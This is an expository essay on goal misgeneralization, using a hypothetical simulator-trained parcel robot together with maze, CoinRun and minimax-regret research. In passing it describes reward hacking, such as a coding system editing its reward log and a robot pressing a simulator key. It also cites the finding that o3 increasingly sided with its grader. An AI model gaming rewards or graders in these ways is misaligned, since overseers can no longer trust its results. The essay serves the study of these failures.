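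A goal learned in a simulator can be about the camera image. To test for this, an experimenter could place a life-size photograph of a delivery pad with a parcel on it near the robot's starting point. A robot with this goal would drive up to the photograph and stop there, still holding its parcel. In the warehouse it would normally make its deliveries, because putting a parcel on the pad is the usual way to get that view, but a safety poster showing a loaded pad could make it stop.

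**The stored position.** In the simulator, a parcel rests on the pad when certain stored numbers have certain values, so it is hard to build a simulated scene that separates the two, though this is easy in the physical world. Imagine the old simulator still running on a computer in the warehouse, with a key that moves the simulated parcel onto the simulated pad. A robot whose goal was about the stored position, and that knew what the key did, would press it and ignore the real parcel. In a warehouse without that computer, nothing the robot does can change the stored position, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives a score of zero for any target a system cannot affect. A robot with this goal would deliver real parcels there only if it acted as though it were still in the simulator.

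A robot trained to put parcels on a green pad may have learned the goal of getting something green under a box. Painting the pad blue and laying a green mat elsewhere would test this, because a robot with this goal takes the parcel to the mat. In the warehouse, its mistakes would begin only after the pad was repainted, when it might leave parcels on a folded green tarpaulin.

**The arrangement "parcel resting on pad".** Real cardboard and paint can form this arrangement as well as simulated ones can. To test whether a robot's goal is about the arrangement, the experimenter could fix a clear plastic sheet a few centimetres above the pad. From the camera's height, a box on the sheet looks like a box on the pad, and there is green beneath it. A robot whose goal is about the image or the colour green would set the parcel on the sheet. A robot whose goal is about the arrangement would push the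 sheet aside or look for a way round it, provided its sensors could detect the sheet. This second robot is the one the designers intended for the warehouse, because it uses the pad whatever its colour and has reason to go back for a parcel that slides off. Whether a goal about simulated pads extends to a real one depends on how thoughts and words come to refer to things, which is the subject of theories of reference.

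Langosco and colleagues ran tests of this kind on game-playing agents. They trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In CoinRun, a platform game, another agent had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. To test whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it every time it got there.

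These tests do not separate a robot's goal from its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that people can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because its basic drives are fairly certain, whereas both the beliefs and the goals of a language model are in doubt. Similarly, a robot that leaves a parcel on the green mat may be anchored to green, or it may be aiming for the pad and mistaking the mat for it. To find out which, the experimenter could let the robot watch staff collect parcels from the blue pad all morning. If it has memory and changes its destination, its belief was mistaken. If it keeps going to the mat, "anchored to green" is the better description, though a policy that never learned to use such evidence would also keep going.

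### Why reward cannot choose among the anchors

The tests matter because training does not do this work by itself. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only on the basis of what the policy observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. In every training level, the five candidates are present together or absent together.
3. Policies that pursue different candidates with equal skill therefore behave alike in training and earn the same reward.
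4. So the reward gives the training process no reason to prefer one of these policies to another.
5. Training still produces one particular network, which will do something definite when the candidates come apart.
6. Whatever determines what it does must be something other than the reward, namely the learner's own biases.

The claim about how weights change is true by construction, but whether the candidates always occur together depends on the simulator, which designers can change. Some crude candidates already occur without the others. While the robot carries a box towards the pad, the box will often overlap the green in the camera's view before any delivery, and a policy that stopped at that point would earn no reward. Training therefore selects against "box somewhere in front of green", but not against "the view from beside a loaded pad".

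The assumption of equal skill is the most questionable, because one goal may be easier to pursue than another. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or give more frequent signs of progress. An easier goal earns more reward early on and can become established before other goals do. In that case reward does influence which goal the network learns, but which goal is easier still depends on the learner.

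A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes part of this argument precise. In training, the parcel robot's actions affect its reward only through the stored positions of the parcel and the pad. The theorem implies that, on their measure of goal-directedness, the robot scores at least as high for those positions as for the reward. Its behaviour in training therefore cannot favour reward over the stored positions as the anchor of its goal.

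*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, gives a similar hypothetical case of a coding system that aims to raise the reward number stored in its log files. If it edits the log, the reward that the training algorithm uses stays the same, so training does not strengthen the motive. If the best it can do is pass the tests, which raises both numbers, the motive does as well in training as any other. The parcel robot is in the second situation. It can change a stored coordinate only by carrying a parcel, so a goal anchored in the simulator's memory would not lower its reward in training.

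The essay calls everything that breaks such ties "implicit priors". These include a preference for simple motives, a preference for motives that take less computation to act on, and whatever the network learned before reinforcement learning began. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out an important influence, the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its motives.

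The most systematic evidence on these biases comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in small mazes, with either one target throughout or two targets in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, recording which object in each pair it reached first. Training had not constrained these choices, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

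Shape generally mattered more than colour. This is the reverse of the yellow-gem result, although both experiments trained neural networks on pictures of mazes, so intuition about which feature is "obvious" is unreliable. Agents also continued to value features of their first target after training on the second, and a feature they already valued could prevent them from learning to value a new one.

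Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts such preferences. It describes each object by a list of features $\phi$ and uses a matrix $S$ to represent how readily the network learns to value each feature. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains to reach an object with features $\phi$, the value it comes to place on another object with features $\phi'$ is

$$V(\phi') = c\,\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}$$

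where $c$ is the value of the training object itself. Suppose that the parcel robot's network learned this way, that its pad was a green rectangle, and that shape had twice the weight of colour in $S$. A blue rectangle would then have a value of $0.8c$ and a round green mat $0.2c$, so the robot would go to the repainted pad. With the weights reversed it would go to the mat, and its training record would be the same in both cases. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single type of network, and their finding about shape may not hold for other types.

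### Can a policy track what it does not observe?

A sceptic could object that the list of anchors is too long. The policy receives only camera images and the readings of its joints and wheels, so on this view the image is the only thing it could be tracking.

This objection is partly correct. If two situations produce exactly the same readings, the policy will act the same way in both, so no test of its behaviour can find a difference. For a simple enough system, the objection is completely correct. Holding a lit match under a thermostat's sensor can make the thermostat switch off the heating in a freezing room, which shows that it tracks the sensor's reading and not the room's temperature.

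The information a system uses is different from the outcome its behaviour serves. A pilot flying through cloud sees only instruments but is still trying to reach the runway. The difference appears in what a system does over time. Suppose the camera shows the parcel on the pad while the sensors in the robot's arm still register its weight. A robot whose goal is to get that image has already achieved it. A robot whose goal is to have the parcel on the pad would check, perhaps by lowering its arm or driving round for another view, and "it aims to put parcels on the pad" predicts that extra effort. The checking could also be explained by adding the second view to the list of images the robot is after, then a third. But an explanation that is extended to fit each new observation predicts nothing in advance, so it is as uninformative as saying that the robot's goal is to produce its own actions.

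The objection is much stronger against the reward and the stored position. The parcel robot's observations contain no information about either, beyond what they reveal about the parcel and the pad. To track them as such, its network would need some representation of the program that trained it, and it is hard to see how it would learn one from a simulated warehouse.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of relying on behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for a language model moving around a grid, extracting its estimate of the distance to the goal and the moves it plans. The same technique might show whether the parcel robot's network encodes the pad separately from the pad's colour.

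### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to including reward among the anchors. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can't do both. He argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce one. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and those computations need not have anything to do with reward.

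Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up trash. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does and to press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because nothing in its history has strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. He argues that people who expect the robot to think about reward from the start might as well expect it to think about the blue wall of the room it was working in.

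Turner argues that training agents for high reward need not make them seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner's essay therefore supports the underdetermination argument, which makes the same point. He also claims that the learner's biases will lead it to settle on something that accompanied reward before it settles on reward itself. This seems right for the parcel robot, whose network has no input for reward.

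The answer is less clear for other systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by calculating the reward of each possible course of action. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, is a reward optimizer, and he limits his own claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. *Reward Function Design* describes an intermediate case. Agents that combine a policy with a critic generally judge a complex plan by the critic's estimate of its value, and that estimate differs from the true reward when the plan is unlike anything in training. Such an agent pursues what its critic has learned to value, which may again be green.

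Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealized agent that learns what its goal is from what it observes, including its rewards. They find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a reward to indicate that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. If a delivery occurs without a reward, or a reward without a delivery, that is evidence against the hypothesis that deliveries are the goal, but never against the hypothesis that reward is. The argument would apply to a parcel robot that kept learning in the warehouse from a reward button pressed by staff, but not to one whose weights are fixed and which receives no reward there.

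Turner also said in 2022 that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders from text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. Højmark and colleagues found that, as reinforcement learning continued, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with what it believed its grader rewarded.

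Pretraining on real data could also help designers give a robot the goal they intend. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes a thought experiment in which a robot first learns about the world from a huge amount of real data, then learns to move by imitating people in a simulator, and then earns reward for approaching diamonds. The trainers swap in other objects and penalize the robot for approaching them, so that being a gem or being shiny no longer goes along with reward. Turner expects the reward to strengthen behaviour that depends on the network's existing concept of a diamond. A parcel robot pretrained this way would start with a concept of parcels on pads drawn from real warehouses, which would make it easier to learn a goal about the intended arrangement. Turner leaves open how to ensure that the concept forms and that the motivation attaches to it.

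## Experiments in which the skill transferred and the goal did not

Reward alone does not determine which feature a policy will track, so researchers have to separate the features and observe the policy's behaviour. They have done this mostly with agents trained in small video games, where moving or recolouring a target takes a few lines of code and training a new agent takes a day or two of computing.

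### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues formally define it as low reward together with behaviour that is better explained by treating the system as an agent with a goal than as a device without one.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the policy must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment. Suppose the warehouse pad stands on a platform that the parcel robot's arm cannot reach, and the robot stacks its parcels at the foot of it. The robot gets no reward and its behaviour looks purposeful, so it could meet the first definition, but it fails because its arm is too short. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a policy as able to do a task if a little extra training would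 make it do the task well.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill in that the agent remains competent. When Langosco and colleagues also changed the contrast of the images in the platform game CoinRun, the agent no longer played competently, so there is no point in asking what goal it was pursuing.

In *specification gaming*, an agent does something its designers did not want but scores well on the reward they wrote, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on that reward. If a parcel robot leaves parcels on a green doormat, a tester can distinguish the two by running the original reward function on the parcel's true position. If the function returns 0, the reward was right and the robot learned the wrong goal. If it returns 1, the reward was wrong, perhaps because a programmer defined the delivery pad as any green surface.

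When people supply the reward, it is harder to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct rewards or was rewarded for the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues cannot tell which kind of failure this was, because OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and some of them may have rewarded such advice.

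### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralization can occur:

1. The training levels vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. Some *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training, comes apart from the intended goal in the new environment.

Without varied training levels, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and then fail at everything in a new environment. If an agent earned high reward in training and keeps its skills in a new environment but earns low reward there, it must be pursuing a proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does.

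The agent may still learn the intended goal when both conditions hold, because the learner's biases determine whether it learns that goal or the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also describe the conditions as weak, since almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

Engineers who use domain randomization meet the first condition on purpose, and if they never vary the pad's colour, the second condition still holds. As engineers get better at transferring skills, a larger share of the remaining failures should come from systems learning the wrong goal.

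### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so that the agents could not succeed by memorizing them. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still played well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would miss an invisible coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

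Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a fraction of the levels. When the fraction was only 2%, agents were much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger fractions reduced this further. Levels with a randomly placed coin are *distinguishing levels*, in which an agent that pursues the proxy goal earns less reward under the intended goal. Designers can also choose levels by regret, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found more robust than domain randomization.

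The CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates future return, learned a different proxy than its policy did. When Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic still gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall that the policy ran through. The policy and the critic shared most of their network and trained on the same reward, so a single training run can produce two proxies.

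In the maze experiment, the agent was a mouse and the target was a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at that corner, and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 cells a side. Agents got better at finding cheese in other parts of the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety helped much less here than in CoinRun.

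The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line had no such positional cue, because the line appeared in a random place each time. In 102 tests, it chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time. Those tests exclude mazes in which it had to cross the line to get to the gem.

In the last of these experiments, the proxy was a means to the intended goal. An agent moved around a maze collecting keys and opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening a chest earned reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test mazes, which held twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many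 it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward.

### A misleading guide and too many shields

Shah and colleagues found their most striking case by accident, in an agent that DeepMind had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape. The correct order changed every episode, and the agent earned reward for visiting the right sphere and lost it for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes walked the route, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the partner left.

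The researchers then swapped the partner for one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, crossing the landscape skilfully but losing reward at sphere after sphere, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This loss of skill reduced its reward much less.

This agent received its latest reward as part of its observation, so it had the information it needed to notice that the guide was wrong and start exploring, but it kept following. The result is evidence against the idea that agents come to pursue reward whenever they can observe it, although following the guide and earning reward had always gone together in training.

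In a second case, only the length of the episode changed between training and testing. An agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid, where it gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields made sense. Later in a long episode, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

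During training, the shield collector earned reward for eating apples and never for collecting shields, so the information that apples were the goal was available. Training did not correct the agent's preference for shields because that preference reduced its reward too little over 25 steps.

Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to produce the failure. Only the misleading guide and InstructGPT, if it counts, failed this way without being designed to. The experiments show that a correct reward can produce a competent agent with the wrong goal, but not how often this happens.

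### Inside the maze agent's network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged at some square.

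The network went to the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split. A shorter straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even when the path was equally long, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have made the network pursue it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. "It learned to go to the corner" is therefore too simple a description of this network.

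They also looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network turns the picture of the maze into 128 small grids of numbers, 32,768 numbers in all. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the cheese's position. To test whether these 11 grids affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, without retraining the network, often sent the mouse towards the corresponding spot in the maze.

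Moving the actual cheese still worked better than any of these edits, so the 11 grids are not the whole mechanism. It is also unclear whether they represent a goal, since they may only record where the cheese is, which a later part of the network then uses or ignores. A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, fits this reading. In the last convolutional layer, many grids each correspond to moving up, right, down or left. These grids lead to the cheese when it is in its training region, but often lead to the top right corner when it is elsewhere. If this reading is right, the network can detect the cheese and still head somewhere else, so the failure would be in its goal and not its perception.

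Other networks may not have such tidy grids. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. Its network used the same grids for every target, at different levels of activity. With every lock removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding one constant to every number in a layer switched the agent's target to the green key in up to 94% of trials, and the agent still found its way around the maze.

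### Predicting goals from training history

Most of these experiments test one agent against one alternative, but Brown and Young wanted a general rule for predicting what an agent will pursue from its training history. Their agents receive an image of an 8-by-8 maze, earn 1 point for reaching a target object and lose 0.1 for every other step. The 12 target objects combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on one target each, and the other 96 were copies of those 12, trained further on a red or black target.

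Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes for testing, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair.

If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are an agent's scores for two objects, Brown and Young's model of its choice is

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

This formula can only fit an agent whose choices are roughly consistent, so it would fail for one that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the rest with 89.73% accuracy. That figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over an enlarged set of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

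Earlier goals can persist strongly in individual agents. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though it had also come to prefer crosses. Another, trained on one red object and then on a red cross, came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the cross alone. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

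Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the real network, with its 4.8 million parameters, by a list $w$ of ten numbers. An object with features $\phi$ then has the value $V(\phi)=\phi^{\top}Sw$, where $S$ is the same matrix as in the earlier formula. The method simulates training by changing $w$ in whatever direction makes the imaginary agent more likely to reach its target. In the simplest case, training on a target with features $\phi_g$ continues until the target's value reaches a fixed level $c$, which gives

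$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{c - V(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

If earlier training has already given the new target a high value, $c - V(\phi_g)$ is small and $w$ hardly changes.

Suppose the parcel robot's network learned this way, with shape again having twice the weight of colour in $S$. After training on green rectangular pads, it assigns a value of $0.8c$ to "rectangle" and $0.2c$ to "green". The engineers discover that the real pads are blue and train it further on blue rectangles. A blue rectangle is already worth $0.8c$, so training only has to add $0.2c$, of which $0.16c$ goes to "rectangle" and $0.04c$ to "blue". The blue pad is now worth $c$ and the robot delivers to it reliably. But a green rectangle is worth $0.96c + 0.2c = 1.16c$, so the robot would choose it over a blue one, even though the second round of training rewarded only deliveries to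 blue pads.

With 57 fitted numbers shared among all 298 agents, the method identified the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% when Brown and Young discounted episodes in which the agent reached neither object. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents trained on one target and used it to predict the behavior of agents trained on two. Its error, measured by how far the predicted probabilities diverged from the observed ones, was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing and 0.264 for a version that considered only the latest target. The simulated history was therefore useful, but the order of events mattered less than the case studies suggest, since on the full data a version that treated both targets as simultaneous did almost as well as the complete method.

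### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Shape mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. They attribute this to a bias towards shape that earlier researchers had found in convolutional networks, the usual kind for processing images. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out what caused the earlier result. One problem was that the program shrank the maze image to 64 by 64 pixels before passing it to the agent, which erased line-shaped objects about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and used a smaller maze to remove this difference, their first agent still chose the yellow gem.

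They then considered how the agent receives colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that uses the green grid cannot see a red line on a black background, so it will go to the yellow gem, and an observer will conclude that it cares more about colour than shape. Which grid an agent learns to use is arbitrary and can change with the random numbers used to start training. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents trained by the same procedure went to the line and many others went to the gem.

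The explanation is incomplete, because on black backgrounds an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Some agents also behaved in ways no other agent did. For example, of 512 agents trained identically except for the random seed, only one was both highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

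The result also depends on which objects are used. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses have the most influence on what an agent comes to value, at 8.9, followed by rings and pluses at 6.1. Blue and red, at 4.8 and 4.5, have more influence than diamonds, at 3.5, and an agent trained on a red diamond pursued red things more strongly than diamonds. The finding that shape outweighs colour is therefore an average over the shapes they drew, each 16 pixels across and easy to make out. A thin diagonal line in a shrunken picture may be a weak shape, in which case the two results need not conflict. This remains unsettled because the experiments also differ in network size and colours, and neither team varied these one at a time.

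The random start is the most troubling part for someone testing a robot. If engineers showed that one trained copy of the parcel robot followed the pad and not the green, they could not assume that a copy retrained the next month with the same program would do the same. Brown and Young argue that the symmetries among their many training histories partly make up for having only one run of each.

### From mazes to machines

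In these experiments, only one thing changed between training and test, such as the position of a coin or the number of keys. The physics and the drawing style stayed the same. The agents' goals failed to transfer even without a reality gap, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented the failure.

The maze experiments offer little guidance about moving an agent into the physical world, which changes nearly everything it observes. If changing the contrast was enough to break the CoinRun agent's play, a camera image of a real coin would presumably break it too. An agent that can no longer play can't show whether a goal about drawn cheese would extend to real cheese. The maze agents also started from random weights and learned only from one game, whereas many robots now start from networks already trained on large numbers of real images.

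*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot controllers on 45 tabletop tasks in simulation and again on a real table with the objects in matching positions. One controller failed 16 of the real trials. These were failures of skill, in which it knocked over or displaced things or put the right object in the wrong place, and none involved the wrong object. But the task told the controller which object to move, so it had less opportunity to learn a wrong target than an agent that has to work out the target from reward.

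Naming the target in an instruction does not always make a robot pursue it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested a Google robot policy inside a model that generates video of what the robot would do. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the policy often headed for a familiar one. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana. The simulated tests predicted that new objects would hurt the policy more than new backgrounds or clutter, and trials on the real robot confirmed this. Like the agents in the mazes, the policy kept its skill at reaching but pursued the wrong target, although it may not have recognized the brush.

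Brown and Young's results suggest that a wrong goal can survive even if the robot goes on learning after it leaves the simulator. Shah and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about relying on continued learning to correct a goal. They placed an agent in a grid with ten trees and rewarded it for each one it cut down. New trees grew faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to cut sparingly. The agent learned throughout, with no separate test. While it was still bad at cutting, cutting faster always earned more reward, and by the time it had become good at it, it had usually cleared the whole grid. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to cut sparingly. When the researchers changed the rules so that no tree could grow once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

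## Whether varying the simulator also corrects the goal

Continued learning is an unreliable way to correct a robot's goal after it leaves the simulator, so designers would like to get the goal right beforehand. Domain randomization, in which engineers vary masses, friction and lighting so that skills carry over to the real world, might do this with little extra work. If they also varied the pad's colour, a robot that had learned to look for green would lose reward wherever the pad was blue. Whether that corrects the goal depends on how often such scenes come up and whether the simulator can produce them.

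### Why rare levels do not correct the goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compare an intended goal with a proxy goal, both written as reward functions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal, so training on it never penalizes a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

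One such policy is enough because a proxy goal may be compatible with several behaviors. In a warehouse with a blue pad and nothing green, a green-seeking robot has no preference about where the parcel goes. It might leave the parcel on the pad, but another robot with the same goal might leave it in a corridor, so the level counts as distinguishing.

In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one.

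Suppose the parcel robot trains on 1,000 simulated scenes. The pad is green in 990 of them. In the other 10, the pad is another colour and a green mat lies elsewhere on the floor, so $\alpha = 0.01$. Ignoring the discount, a robot that skilfully carries parcels to anything green delivers correctly in 990 scenes and scores 0.99, while a robot that looks for the pad scores 1.00. In a new set of scenes where 90% of the pads are another colour, so $\beta = 0.9$, the green-seeking robot scores 0.10 and the pad-seeking robot still scores 1.00.

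Ordinary training, including domain randomization, maximizes average return and in practice stops somewhat short of the optimum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that training tolerates, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

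$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}J_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ <\ \max_{\pi'}J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\beta C$$

where $J$ is the average return under the intended goal. The policy is good enough for training to accept, and it does badly in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy is also optimal for the intended goal on non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1, the whole return, on a distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. For the green-seeking robot, the loss is 0.01 in training and 0.90 in the new scenes. An engineer who sees a training score of 0.99 would probably attribute the missing 0.01 to noise and stop there.

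The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. It does not account for the learner's biases, which affect whether this happens. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that passed through a stage of this kind. The cheese in its maze was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Stopping training in the middle phase would have produced an agent that preferred the corner, even though the cheese was usually elsewhere.

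### Training on the levels with the most regret

The ten scenes without a green pad hold all the evidence against the green-seeking robot, but they make up only 1% of its training. *Minimax regret* training can raise that share. A second program, the *adversary*, chooses a distribution $\Lambda$ over levels that makes the policy's average regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case small:

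$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\Lambda}\left[\text{Regret}_{\xi}(\pi)\right],\qquad \text{Regret}_{\xi}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\xi}(\pi')-J_{\xi}(\pi)$$

The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst case satisfies

$$J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels, whatever the proxy goal and however rare the distinguishing levels were in the designers' original mixture.

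In their proof, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy observes which level it is in, so one policy could in principle have zero regret on every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret over any mixture of those levels is also at most $\varepsilon$.

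The green-seeking robot would have a regret of 0 in each of the 990 scenes with a green pad and 1 in each of the other ten. The adversary would then train it on those ten alone, where it scores zero. If the robot overreacted and learned to avoid green, its regret would jump to 1 in the 990 scenes and the adversary would switch back to them. Only a robot that delivers to the pad whatever its colour has low regret in every scene. Nobody has to identify green as the proxy, because the adversary only searches for scenes in which the robot could have scored higher.

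An adversary that looked only for low scores would work less well. Some scenes might have the pad behind a locked door, so that every robot scores zero there. The adversary would keep choosing those scenes, though the robot learns nothing from them. Their regret is zero because no policy could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against the lowest expected return can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low maximum return.

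The guarantee weakens if the policy cannot tell which level it is in, and the parcel robot may not be able to, because it has only its camera and joint sensors. Suppose that in some scenes the pad is behind one of two identical doors and the robot has time to open only one. If the two cases are equally likely, any policy fails at least half the time, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.5. The objective then provides no incentive to reduce regret below 0.5 on any other level. A robot that took every second parcel to the green mat when the pad was blue would still satisfy it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that training keeps lowering regret on the remaining levels once the worst-case regret can go no lower.

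They also assume that the reward function is correct on the distinguishing levels, which are the unusual scenes that designers are least likely to have checked. If a programmer defined the pad as any green surface, regret would be highest for a robot that ignored green mats, and the adversary would train it to use them.

### Randomization and regret in three mazes

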